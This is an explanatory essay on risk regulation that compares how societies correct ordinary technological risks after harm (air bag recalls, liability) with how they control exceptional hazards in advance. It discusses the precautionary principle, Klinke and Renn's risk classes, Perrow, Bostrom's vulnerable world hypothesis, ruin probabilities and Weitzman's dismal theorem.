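# Distinguishing exceptional technological hazards from ordinary innovation risk

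## Why are most new technologies allowed first and corrected later?

Most countries let people build and sell most new technologies without first showing that they are safe. If a product hurts someone, courts award damages, regulators order recalls and engineers change the design. Governments license, contain or ban a few technologies before anyone has been harmed, because the harm might be too large or too lasting to put right. Telling these few from the rest is an old problem in risk regulation, and disputes over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have made it pressing.

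Ex ante control means rules that apply before harm occurs, such as licences, bans and containment. Ex post correction means the remedies that follow harm, namely liability, recalls and revised standards. A technology carries ordinary innovation risk if ex post correction can deal with its failures, because the losses are limited, visible and mostly possible to compensate. It is an exceptional hazard if the possible harm is so large, fast, widespread or irreversible that correction may come too late.

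Most new technologies are allowed first mainly because innovation tends to be beneficial. The legal scholar Edward Parson notes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that people take up new products voluntarily, often with enthusiasm, and that public funding for research presumes a benefit. *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance*, from the Mercatus Center, a US research centre that favours light regulation, argues that people cope with major changes by constantly experimenting and learning from the results. But Parson also notes that the benefits of an innovation are usually concrete and immediate and go to particular buyers and sellers, while the harms are more often delayed, unexpected and spread across the public. So somebody nearly always has a reason to press ahead, but the people who will be harmed may not yet know they have a reason to object.

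### Hazard, risk and uncertainty

A hazard is something that can cause harm, however likely or unlikely that harm is. The Society for Risk Analysis (2018) gives explosions, toxic materials and pathogens as examples. Risk combines the chance of harm with its size. A virus is the same hazard in a locked freezer as in a crowded room, but the risk is much greater in the room.

Analysts often reduce risk to a single number, the expected loss, which they calculate by multiplying the probability of each possible accident by the size of its loss and adding up the results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), this usage entered risk analysis with a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety and is now standard in many disciplines. A one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths and a one-in-ten-million chance of 100 million deaths both give an expected loss of ten deaths, but a society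 could learn from the smaller accident and carry on. The Society for Risk Analysis cautions that expected losses are informative for large populations and for individual risk, "but not otherwise". Whether they can guide a choice that might end in ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, is a question for decision theory.

Decision theorists speak of uncertainty when they can list the possible outcomes of an activity but cannot put reliable probabilities on them, and of ignorance when they cannot even complete the list. An engineer with long records of how often a component breaks can treat its failure rate as known, but for a new type of component there are only expert estimates. Most new technologies start out with only such estimates. People learn the actual failure rates through ordinary use, from failures that also harm early users.

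### How ordinary correction works

The car air bag is a good example, partly because its makers did test it. Before carmakers fitted air bags in large numbers, around 1990, engineers ran simulated crashes with dummies of many sizes, including ones representing infants and pregnant women. Air bags still injured many people, most of them lightly, and killed some. They inflated with enough force to kill someone sitting very close, even in a crash that was otherwise not severe.

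Each of these failures was small, affecting only the people in one car, and officials could see them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, keeps a database of fatal crashes and runs special investigations. By November 1996, NHTSA had linked passenger-side air bags to the deaths of 31 children and one 98-year-old woman. It had also found 19 minor to moderate crashes in which a driver's air bag had been fatal. The cases suggested that small or elderly drivers who wore no seat belt were in more danger than others.

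In 1997 the federal government corrected its own standard by changing the crash test, which let carmakers fit air bags that inflated less forcefully. A gentler air bag might do less for a large, unbelted person in a severe crash. But for children up to the age of 12 in the front seat, the risk of dying in a frontal crash was 45 percent lower with the redesigned air bags than with the first generation. The NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2008) lists 284 confirmed air-bag-related deaths by the start of 2008, 180 of them children. Deaths had by then fallen so far that the NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2010) presents the episode as a model for later corrections.

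An injured person or a bereaved family can also sue the manufacturer, and the prospect of paying compensation gives manufacturers a reason to take care beforehand. Recalls protect people who have not yet been harmed. Years after the first redesign, air bag inflators from the Japanese supplier Takata turned out to explode, sometimes in minor crashes. NHTSA oversaw free repairs for about 67 million Takata air bags across 19 vehicle manufacturers. The feedback was sometimes slow. Claims Journal (2024) reported the 28th confirmed US death since 2009, from a crash in 2018. Takata went bankrupt in 2017, but the carmakers could still carry out repairs.

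Correction worked in these cases because four conditions held. First, the loss was bounded, since a defective air bag can kill the person in front of it but the defect can't spread to other cars. Second, failures were visible, because a fatal crash leaves a wreck and an official record. Third, people had time to react, because deaths accumulated over years and a redesign could still save most of those who would otherwise have died. Fourth, someone was able to pay.

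Economists have studied the last of these most closely. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984) shows why neither lawsuits nor regulation alone reduces risk to the right level. Regulators know too little about individual risks, and liability deters less when injurers might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay for the damage. Using both is generally better. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* adds that the choice between them also depends on administrative cost and on whether firms or officials know more about the danger. Air bags had both kinds of control, with a federal test before sale and lawsuits and recalls afterwards. "Allowed first" is therefore a matter of degree. Even ordinary products usually face some rules in advance, but mistakes in those rules are tolerable because people will find and fix them.

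### A case in which all four conditions can fail

Suppose a laboratory accidentally releases a virus that passes easily between people. If each infected person infects two others, and each round of infection takes five days, one case leads to about a million new cases in the twentieth round, a hundred days later. The only natural limit on the loss is the number of people who can catch the disease. Unlike a defective inflator, which reaches 67 million cars only if factories keep making it, a virus can spread without anyone producing more of it.

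Feedback may also arrive late. Doctors may notice the outbreak only after several rounds of infection, because the first patients may seem to have an ordinary winter illness or may pass the virus on before they feel unwell. On the same figures, waiting 25 days multiplies the number of new infections by 32. No one can recall a virus from the people who carry it. Liability would also have both of the weaknesses that Shavell found, because the damage from a pandemic would far exceed what a laboratory and its insurers could pay, and victims might never be able to prove where the virus came from.

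Not every release would end this way, because an outbreak dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Isolation or vaccines can bring that number down, but they work best if somebody has prepared them in advance, so relying on them is no longer purely correction after the fact.

Correction can also fail when a technology's harms emerge slowly. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) share the view, common among social scientists who study decisions, that trial and error is a necessary part of dealing with complex problems. But they find it unreliable for some environmental dangers, because a single trial may expose the whole globe, the damage may be irreversible, and evidence of error may take decades to appear. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate, and evidence on lead and asbestos took longer. The number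 of chemicals is a further obstacle, since more than 60,000 were in commercial use in the United States when they wrote.

Morone and Woodhouse reached a less gloomy conclusion than this list suggests. They wanted to explain why, after so many dire warnings, risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. Luck was one possible reason, and another was that the harm had not yet appeared. But they also found that regulators had often done more than wait for errors, by limiting the damage a failure could do and testing for dangers before experience revealed them. This is encouraging for dangers that can be tested on a small scale, but much less so for those that appear only at full scale.

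### The Collingridge dilemma

Correction may come too late, but acting earlier means acting before enough is known. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young and easy to control, too little is known about its harmful effects to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

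Correcting a technology later is slow and expensive because the technology becomes entrenched. As it spreads, firms invest in it, workers build careers on it and customers arrange their lives around it, so all of them have something to lose if it changes. Cars are a familiar example. As Parson puts it, societies put millions of dirty cars on the road and only then began to clean them up.

Taken literally, the dilemma would make control impossible, but Parson argues that experience over the past few decades refutes this. A new technology can do harm through a well-understood mechanism. For example, chemists can work out what a factory will emit even if its process is unfamiliar. In other cases the danger is confined to a few facilities with competent operators, who can build in several layers of protection. Regulators have had more trouble with newly discovered causes of harm, harms that depend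 on how people respond to an invention, and broad capabilities that are hard to define. Parson adds that catching up late counts as success only if nature can withstand the damage without collapsing suddenly in the meantime.

Collingridge advised keeping technologies correctable. Genus and Stirling list several ways to do this, including keeping alternatives open and choosing designs that still perform tolerably when someone has made a mistake. For instance, a system of many small units is easier to change than a few very large plants with specialised infrastructure. These methods help with entrenchment, but they do less about harm that occurs in full the first time something goes wrong.

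### The weak and strong precautionary principles

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protective action before anyone has proved harm. The standard weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, when there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", governments should not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. It does not specify which measures to take, and governments can still reject those that cost too much.

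The standard strong version of the precautionary principle comes from a meeting of scientists, lawyers and activists in the United States, recorded in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Under this version, people should take precautions when an activity threatens human health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and the activity's proponent, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". The threat need not be serious or irreversible, and the precautions need not pass a cost test. The participants objected that existing policy gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove what had hurt them.

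The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* interprets the strong version as requiring the proponent to show safety up to some threshold, just as an opponent would otherwise have to show danger up to some threshold. Critics often read the strong version as a demand for proof of absolute safety, which nobody could supply, but the article treats this reading as a misconception. Much depends on where the threshold lies, and the Wingspread text does not set one.

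A more serious objection concerns lost benefits. The OECD chapter *The PP and innovation* imagines a regulator with modern scientific knowledge deciding whether to approve the first steam engine. The regulator might well refuse because of global warming, and so forgo the escape from general scarcity that industrialisation brought. The chapter suggests that the regulator could instead allow the engine subject to periodic reviews, or start with small pilots and tighten the rules as evidence came in. That is sensible for steam engines, whose worst effects built up over generations, but it assumes that a pilot can fail safely, which is in doubt with a self-spreading pathogen.

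### False alarms and missed warnings

Any rule for acting on incomplete evidence can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a warning that led to costly restrictions on something that proved safe. A missed warning is one that proved right but that people ignored or acted on too late. These parallel what statisticians call type I errors (seeing an effect that is not there) and type II errors (overlooking one that is).

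With a fixed body of evidence, reducing missed warnings tends to increase false alarms, and vice versa, because both depend on how much suspicion is enough to trigger action. In an invented example, ten of 100 new products are dangerous. A regulator who insists on strong evidence might restrict six of the dangerous products and five harmless ones, leaving four missed warnings and five false alarms. With a lower standard, the same regulator might restrict nine of the dangerous products and 30 harmless ones. The lower standard prevents three missed warnings but adds 25 false alarms. If all mistakes of the same type are equally harmful, it is worthwhile only when a missed warning does more than about eight times as much harm as a false alarm.

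Scientists and safety regulators therefore have reason to set different standards. Scientists usually guard most carefully against false positives, because an error accepted as knowledge can mislead later work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with a suspected defect in an aircraft engine, where it is better to delay the flight and find nothing wrong than to take off with a faulty engine. That choice is easy because a delay does far less harm than a crash. It is harder when the precaution is to hold back a whole technology for years.

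Only better evidence can reduce both errors at once, and the burden of proof affects who looks for it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a firm that must show its product is safe has a reason to investigate, while a firm that can sell until someone proves harm may prefer not to know. But a ban on using a product also prevents the experience that might have shown the ban was a mistake.

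## Which properties make a hazard exceptional?

To decide which technologies to control before they cause harm, regulators need signs that a new hazard is more like a self-spreading virus than a faulty air bag. The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU) looks mainly at how far the damage could spread, how long it would last and how well anyone can estimate it. The sociologist Charles Perrow looked at how the parts of a technology affect one another, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how many people would be able to cause a disaster. These tests give the same result for cars but different results for nuclear power.

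### Eight criteria for comparing risks

Two social scientists, Ortwin Renn and Andreas Klinke, did most of the work on the WBGU's scheme in the late 1990s. Klinke and Renn (1999), in *Prometheus Unbound*, compare risks on eight criteria:

- Damage potential is the amount of harm that the hazard can cause.
- Probability of occurrence is the likelihood of that harm.
- Incertitude is the uncertainty that remains after analysts have estimated the probabilities, up to and including plain ignorance.
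- Ubiquity is how widely the damage would spread geographically.
- Persistency is how long the damage would last.
- Reversibility is whether people could restore the earlier situation, for example by replanting a forest or cleaning up a river.
- Delay effect is the time between the event that starts the harm and the harm itself.
- Potential for mobilisation is how far the risk offends people's interests or values and so provokes fear and social conflict.

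The last six come from research into how people perceive risks. Several countries, including Denmark and the Netherlands, were already using or considering such criteria. Klinke and Renn connect two of them with fairness, because widespread damage raises questions of justice between people alive today and lasting damage raises questions of justice towards later generations.

### Why risk-benefit analysis works only in the normal area

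Klinke and Renn then sort risks into a normal, an intermediate and an intolerable area. A risk is in the normal area if scientists understand it well, the worst case is small, and the damage would be local, short-lived and reversible. For these risks they recommend risk-benefit analysis, in which officials compare expected losses with benefits and give no extra weight to large accidents. This is acceptable because the expected loss, which is probability multiplied by damage, is close to the actual threat.

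Klinke and Renn consider a simple balance of risks and benefits inadequate outside the normal area, because the estimates are unreliable, the damage may be global and irreversible, and "wide-ranging negative surprises are not excluded". Suppose a new chemical promises benefits worth $50 million, and analysts put the expected loss at $10 million. If their estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, the chemical is still worth having. If it could be wrong by a factor of 100, the expected loss could be anything from $100,000 to $1 billion, and the comparison can't show whether the benefits exceed it. Klinke and Renn think society is right to be averse to risk in such cases, and they recommend containment, new forms of liability and other precautions.

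A risk is intolerable when its potential damage is high and its probability is close to one. Technologies with risks in the intermediate area can remain in use while people try to move those risks into the normal area by learning more or reducing the possible damage. If both fail, society must decide whether the benefit is large enough to justify living with the danger. WBGU's *World in Transition* accepts that nobody can guard against every global risk, because taking opportunities always means taking risks.

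### The six risk classes

Eight criteria allow a huge number of combinations, so Klinke and Renn look for risks that are extreme on at least one criterion. They group these into six classes with names from Greek mythology.

| Class | Probability | Damage | Distinguishing feature | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Low | High | Experts can estimate both fairly well | Nuclear power, dams, large chemical plants |
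| Cyclops | Uncertain | High | Experts can estimate only the damage | Earthquakes, AIDS, nuclear early warning systems |
| Pythia | Uncertain | Uncertain | Experts suspect harm but cannot estimate it | Sudden climate shifts, mad cow disease, some genetic engineering |
| Pandora's box | Uncertain | Uncertain | Effects are widespread, lasting and irreversible | Persistent organic pollutants, hormone-disrupting chemicals |
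| Cassandra | High | High | Harm comes after a long delay | Gradual climate change, loss of biodiversity |
| Medusa | Low | Low | The public is much more worried than the experts | Electromagnetic fields |

Klinke and Renn recommend a different response for each class. For dams and nuclear plants, they favor research into less dangerous substitutes and strict liability, which gives operators a reason to reduce the possible damage by making them legally responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Pythia and Pandora risks call for precaution, such as limits on where and when people may use a technology. The science is fairly clear for Cassandra risks, where people ignore a real danger, and Medusa risks, where people fear a minor one, so the main remedy is public discussion.

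A risk can change class as people learn about it. Klinke and Renn imagine a long-lasting chemical that may have irreversible effects, which they put in the class "Pandora's box". If regulators can stop it from spreading everywhere, it moves to the class "Pythia". It becomes a "Cyclops" risk once researchers can estimate the damage, and a "Sword of Damocles" if they then find that the probability is low. So a hazard may be exceptional partly because people do not yet know enough about it, and research can make it less exceptional.

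### Perrow's test: complexity and tight coupling

Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. According to Piccard's *Book Review* (2011), written for a university course, the sequence of failures took 13 seconds. It started when two cooling pumps stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from some seals. Emergency pumps came on, but maintenance workers had left the valves in front of them closed two days earlier. A relief valve then stuck open and let radioactive cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

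The operators did not realise how much water the reactor was losing, and they cut back the emergency supply, as they had been trained to do. More than half of the core melted. The encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* notes that the operators could easily have dealt with any of the four failures on its own.

Perrow concluded that accidents of this kind are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that small failures can combine in ways that neither designers nor operators expect. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others, with little slack and no time to think. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact simply, so engineers can understand a failure even if they cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher.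 A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Adding safety devices may not help, since these can also fail or interact unexpectedly. Better management also has limits, because tight coupling requires central control, while unexpected interactions require operators to be free to use their own judgement.

Most such accidents are not catastrophes, so Perrow judged each technology by comparing its catastrophic potential, including that of ordinary component failures, with the cost of the alternatives. He argued that society should abandon technologies with high catastrophic potential and cheap alternatives, such as nuclear power and nuclear weapons. It should restrict some marine transport and some DNA research, and tolerate and improve the rest, including chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road traffic.

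Some of these verdicts have held up better than others. In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of toxic gas that killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, so one of the worst industrial disasters in history came from a technology that Perrow would have tolerated. *Accidents, Normal* does not count Bhopal or the 1986 explosion of the Chernobyl nuclear reactor as a true system accident, because in both cases designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. Complexity and coupling may explain why some accidents are unavoidable, but they are not needed to explain the worst ones.

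A hazard with high catastrophic potential is not necessarily likely to cause a catastrophe. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, because a disaster on that scale also requires unfavorable wind, people living nearby and a lack of warning.

Experts still disagree about whether people can reliably prevent accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems such as nuclear plants. *Accidents, Normal* says that people may in time make nuclear plants highly reliable, since most systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have become less so. Air traffic controllers, for example, loosened the coupling in their system by keeping aircraft in separate, narrow lanes. But after the 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, Perrow (2011) maintained that such accidents are inevitable. The systems engineer Nancy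 Leveson studies the same features as Perrow but is more confident that people can manage them safely (*High reliability organizations*, 2019). The political scientist Scott Sagan found that Perrow's theory explained accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system better than a rival theory that emphasizes training and a strong commitment to safety.

Perrow's verdict on nuclear power also depends on what would replace it. As Piccard notes, Perrow left out the main harms of burning fossil fuels because they are diffuse and occur in normal operation. A coal-fired power station therefore looks safer on this test than it is.

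### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Perrow was mainly concerned with accidents. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), also considers deliberate attacks and harm that people cause by following ordinary incentives. A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a piece of glass, some metal and a battery would be enough. Every large population includes a few people who would cause mass destruction out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, a group Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual". If bombs were that easy to make, these people would destroy many cities even though almost everyone wanted to prevent it.

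Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could make civilisation vulnerable:

- In Type-1, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual is extremely likely to devastate civilisation.
- In Type-2a, powerful actors have both the ability to devastate civilisation and a reason to use it, for example if whichever nuclear power struck first would be safe from retaliation.
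- In Type-2b, a great many actors each gain from doing slight damage that adds up to devastation, as they would if global warming were several times worse than it is.
- In Type-0, a technology has a hidden risk, and people who expect it to be beneficial cause the devastation by accident.

The Type-0 case has a partial precedent. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it could not. In 1954, however, the designers of an American hydrogen bomb predicted a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction.

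Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. In his definitions, he also assumes that the police cannot reliably stop individuals and that no world body can reliably make states cooperate. He leaves open whether any technology would meet these conditions.

A Type-1 vulnerability depends on a technology being both easy to use and highly destructive. Suppose 100,000 people could carry out an attack, and each independently has a one-in-100,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one attack that year is then about 63 percent. Civilisation could survive many such attacks if each destroyed part of a city, but not even one that released a pathogen able to kill billions. Bostrom therefore thinks that the world might not be vulnerable if five semi-skilled people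 could build a small nuclear device in a year, but that it would be if they could make such a pathogen with the same effort.

The physicist Michael Nielsen calls such technologies "recipes for ruin". In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology* (2024), he expects that people will one day discover some, and that superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) would speed up their discovery. But he adds that the danger depends on the surroundings as well as the recipe, since a pathogen that would devastate one population may not harm one that is already immune. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

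### Scoring four technologies

The table applies the three tests to car crashes, a nuclear power plant, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and an engineered pathogen that spreads between people. CFCs are gases, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, that damage the ozone layer. The scores are rough judgements based on Klinke and Renn's definitions.

| | Car crashes | Nuclear power plant | CFCs | Engineered pathogen |
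|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage potential | Small per crash, large in total | High | High | Extremely high |
| Probability | High and well known | Low | Unknown at first, later high | Unknown |
| Incertitude | Low | Moderate | Very high at first, later low | High |
| Ubiquity | Local | Regional | Global | Global |
| Persistency | Low | Decades or longer | Decades | Possibly permanent |
| Reversibility | High, except for the victims | Partial and slow | Slow, once emissions stop | Low once it has spread |
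| Delay effect | None | Years for cancers | Decades | Days to weeks |
| Mobilisation | Low | High | Low at first, later high | Low before an outbreak |
| WBGU class | None | Sword of Damocles | Pandora's box, later Cassandra | Cyclops or Pythia |
| Perrow's verdict | Tolerate and improve | Abandon | Not covered | Restrict, as with some DNA research |
| Bostrom's type | None | None | Similar to Type-2b | Type-1 if easy to make |

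Cars kill more than a million people a year, far more than nuclear power has killed in its entire history, but they count as ordinary under all three tests. *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance* (Klinke and Renn, 2006) explicitly leaves car crashes out of its classes because each one does limited damage. It also matters how deaths are distributed. Perrow compared 50 road deaths across a whole state over a holiday weekend with 50 deaths from a nuclear accident in a town of 100 people. Only the road deaths leave the survivors with a functioning community. A hazard can therefore be exceptional even if it kills fewer people in an average year than an ordinary one.

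The tests differ most on the nuclear plant. Perrow would abandon it. Klinke and Renn would try to bring it into the normal area with better engineering and strict liability, and leave society to decide whether to tolerate any remaining danger. On Bostrom's definitions it is not a civilisational vulnerability, because even a very bad reactor accident would kill far less than 15 percent of humanity. These judgements are partly compatible, because Bostrom is looking for threats to civilisation and Perrow for any technology that could kill hundreds of people at once. A regulator must therefore decide how large a community it is trying to keep alive before it can judge whether a hazard is exceptional.

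Perrow's test does not cover hazards like CFCs, which damaged the ozone layer even though the refrigerators and spray cans that contained them worked as intended. The WBGU criteria suit such hazards better because they include global spread, persistence and delay.

The WBGU criteria include no separate criterion for how many people are able to cause a harm. The engineered pathogen would be much more dangerous if any biology graduate could make it than if only three government laboratories could, but under these criteria the difference affects only its probability, which nobody can estimate. Bostrom's test makes the number of capable people central. The WBGU also has no criterion for speed. Its delay criterion covers harm that develops so slowly that people fail to notice it, but harm can also develop too fast for anyone to respond, which is part of what Perrow meant by tight coupling. A list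 of risk attributes published by the US National Academies does include the speed of adverse events.

### Can the criteria be weighed against one another?

Critics can object that eight criteria are useless without a way to combine them. Suppose an official scores the nuclear plant 4 out of 5 for the damage a single event could do and 2 for geographic spread. CFCs score 2 for damage and 5 for spread. If both criteria count equally, CFCs are worse, by seven points to six. If damage counts double, the nuclear plant is worse, by ten points to nine. The official cannot determine by measurement which weights are correct.

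In Klinke and Renn's scheme, an extreme value on a single criterion can be enough to take a risk out of the normal area, even if the risk scores well on the others. Some risks can also be compared without choosing weights for the criteria. The pathogen is at least as bad as the nuclear plant on damage, incertitude, spread and reversibility, so most reasonable weightings would rank it as the worse hazard.

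This works for identifying exceptional hazards but not for ranking them, for instance to divide a budget between two of them. It also still requires a judgement much like choosing weights, because somebody has to decide how much damage or persistence counts as extreme. Klinke and Renn acknowledge that choosing the criteria and trading them off are value judgements. They want experts to estimate the risks, and political bodies to set priorities after consulting the people affected. This division of labour is reasonable, but it means that two countries with the same evidence could put the same technology in different areas.

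### Does counting public alarm reward panic?

Mobilisation is the most controversial of the eight criteria. If public fear makes a risk more serious, campaigners could get a harmless technology restricted by frightening people. Perrow is open to this criticism because he argued that society should avoid even technologies that people fear by mistake, since "unreasonable fears are nevertheless real fears".

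Klinke and Renn place risks that alarm the public but that experts consider small in their Medusa class, which belongs to the normal area. For these risks they recommend independent information, further research and a say for the public in licensing decisions. They do not recommend a ban, but admit that regulators who have been through bitter public disputes may choose one anyway. They cite the protests against nuclear waste transports in Germany as an example of how strong the reaction to a small health risk can be.

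There are also reasons not to ignore alarm altogether. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) begin *The Social Amplification of Risk* by observing that risks experts consider minor often have substantial social and economic effects. The public may also be responding to something real. Perrow discusses a survey of 30 activities in which experts and lay people largely agreed on how dreaded, familiar or potentially catastrophic each activity was, but disagreed about its overall risk. The experts seemed to judge risk by expected deaths, while the public gave more weight to uncertainty, catastrophe and effects on future generations.

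But incertitude, damage potential and persistency already cover those concerns, so counting the resulting alarm would count them twice. An unfair distribution of risks and benefits is a separate matter, which Klinke and Renn listed as its own criterion in 2006. The rest of mobilisation helps in deciding how to consult and inform people, but it is weak evidence that a hazard is exceptional. A lack of alarm is also weak evidence of safety. CFCs were in use for more than 40 years before chemists warned in 1974 that they could destroy ozone, and for most of that time the public had no reason to worry about them.

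## When does weighing expected costs and benefits break down?

Klinke and Renn accept a simple weighing of risks against benefits only for hazards that scientists understand well and whose damage is small and reversible. Economists and philosophers have tried to work out what goes wrong when this method is applied to other hazards, and which rule should replace it. Some conclude that weighing expected costs and benefits fails completely once ruin is possible, while others find that it still works and can justify very expensive precautions.

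### A case in which expected value works

Under the expected-value rule, a decision maker weights each option's benefits and losses by their probabilities and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose a road authority can build a median barrier on a dangerous highway for $300 million. Its engineers expect the barrier to prevent four deaths a year for 20 years, or 80 in all. US agencies routinely value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules (Charles Jones, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, 2025). The expected benefit is therefore $800 million, so the authority should build the barrier.

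The rule works well for the authority because the deaths prevented are spread across many separate crashes, so the true number will probably be close to 80. Even if the barrier prevents only half as many deaths as the engineers expect, it is still worth $400 million. After a few years they can check the crash records and do better on the next road, because no single crash is bad enough to shut the authority down.

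### Ruin under repetition

A gambler who loses everything may not get a second chance. Suppose a gambler starts with $1,000 and stakes everything on each round of a game, with a 90 percent chance of doubling the money and a 10 percent chance of losing it all. Each round raises the gambler's expected wealth by 80 percent, so the expected-value rule favors playing every time. After 20 rounds, the expected wealth is about $127 million, but the chance of having any money left is only 12 percent. A few very rich winners raise the average, and a gambler who plays only one sequence of rounds will probably not be among them.

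A society that runs a risk of ruin also goes through only one sequence of outcomes. If the chance of ruin is p each year, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of ruin within that time is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 1 percent a year, this comes to about 10 percent over a decade and 63 percent over a century. At 0.1 percent a year, it is below 10 percent over a century and reaches 63 percent over a thousand years.

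Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. Each exposure may look reasonable on its own, but if people keep accepting such exposures, one will eventually be fatal.

This conclusion is too strong, because it depends on how large the risk is and whether it persists. If the chance of ruin is one in a billion a year, it takes almost 700 million years for ruin to become more likely than not. A risk can also shrink as people learn. If the annual chance starts at 1 percent and halves every decade, the total chance of ruin never exceeds about 18 percent. Repetition is a good reason not to accept a constant risk of ruin indefinitely, but a society may reasonably accept a temporary risk if it is bringing that risk down.

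### Taleb's rule and genetically modified crops

Nassim Nicholas Taleb and his co-authors would apply the precautionary principle only when harm is systemic, meaning that it can spread through a whole system, and when the result could be total and irreversible. For other hazards, they recommend ordinary risk management, including cost-benefit analysis.

Taleb and colleagues also consider whether the losses have a fat tail, which means that extreme outcomes are much likelier than under a bell curve. Wealth has a fat tail. One person can own more than the poorest two billion people together, whereas no adult weighs as much as ten average adults. When losses are distributed this way, a single event can outweigh all the others, so a long record of small losses is weak evidence that a large one won't happen. Their example is the 2008 financial crisis. Economic data had looked stable since the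 1980s, but banks had become so dependent on one another that a local failure could spread to all of them.

By this test, nuclear power is mostly an ordinary risk. A reactor accident can be terrible for a region, but experts have studied the danger closely and it does not spread around the world, so officials can weigh costs and benefits as long as the amount of nuclear power stays limited. The principle does not apply to vaccination either, but it does apply to genetically modified (GM) crops. Perrow recommended nearly the reverse, abandoning nuclear power and restricting only some DNA research.

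Taleb and colleagues argue that GM crops can crossbreed with wild plants, after which nobody can separate the two. Many foods contain processed corn, and by 2014 almost 90 percent of US corn and 94 percent of US soybeans were genetically modified. An error could therefore reach a large part of the food supply before anyone noticed it.

Defenders of GM crops argue that farmers have changed plants' genes for thousands of years. Taleb and colleagues respond that traditional breeding works slowly and locally, so a harmful variety dies out before it spreads, whereas engineers can put a fish gene into a tomato and farmers can plant the result everywhere within a few years. But speed and uniformity are not unique to genetic engineering. Breeders also create new varieties by exposing seeds to radiation, and the Irish potato famine, which the paper uses as an example of the danger of planting a single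 variety, involved an ordinary potato. This suggests that the principle should cover any crop that farmers plant very widely and uniformly, whatever method produced it.

Another defence of GM crops is that potatoes and tomatoes came to Europe from the Americas without causing an ecological disaster. Taleb and colleagues compare this argument to calling Russian roulette safe because the last player survived. They are right that a few successes are weak evidence against a small chance of ruin. But the same point applies to any new crop or food, not only GM crops.

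The main weakness in the case Taleb and colleagues make against GM crops is that they show how a modified gene might spread around the world, but not how it would then destroy the food supply or the biosphere. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that foods from GM crops were less safe than foods from conventional ones. Taleb and colleagues had already rejected this type of evidence, arguing that a hidden risk of ruin leaves no trace until it is too late. But if so, almost no evidence could show a spreading technology to be safe. Their distinction between local and systemic harm helps in deciding which hazards need a closer look, but it cannot replace an account of how the harm would happen.

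### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion about climate change using standard economic tools. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2008) asks how much people should give up today to be slightly better off in a future that might be catastrophic.

Whether weighing expected costs and benefits breaks down depends on how far people's consumption might fall, because an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. In a standard formula, the value of an extra unit of consumption is c^(−η), where c is consumption relative to today and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level, and a million times as much if it has fallen to a thousandth.

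To find the expected value of an extra unit of consumption, an economist multiplies its value at each level of consumption by the probability of that level and adds up the results. Suppose each step down in consumption makes people ten times poorer and the extra unit therefore 100 times more valuable. If each step is also 1,000 times less likely than the one before, its contribution is ten times smaller and the total is finite. If each step is only 50 times less likely, its contribution is twice as large as the one before and the total grows without limit.

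This second case is the dismal theorem. It rests on three assumptions:

- The probability of extreme losses has a fat tail, so it falls more slowly than the value of an extra unit rises.
- The value of an extra unit rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.
- Nothing sets a lower bound on how far consumption could fall.

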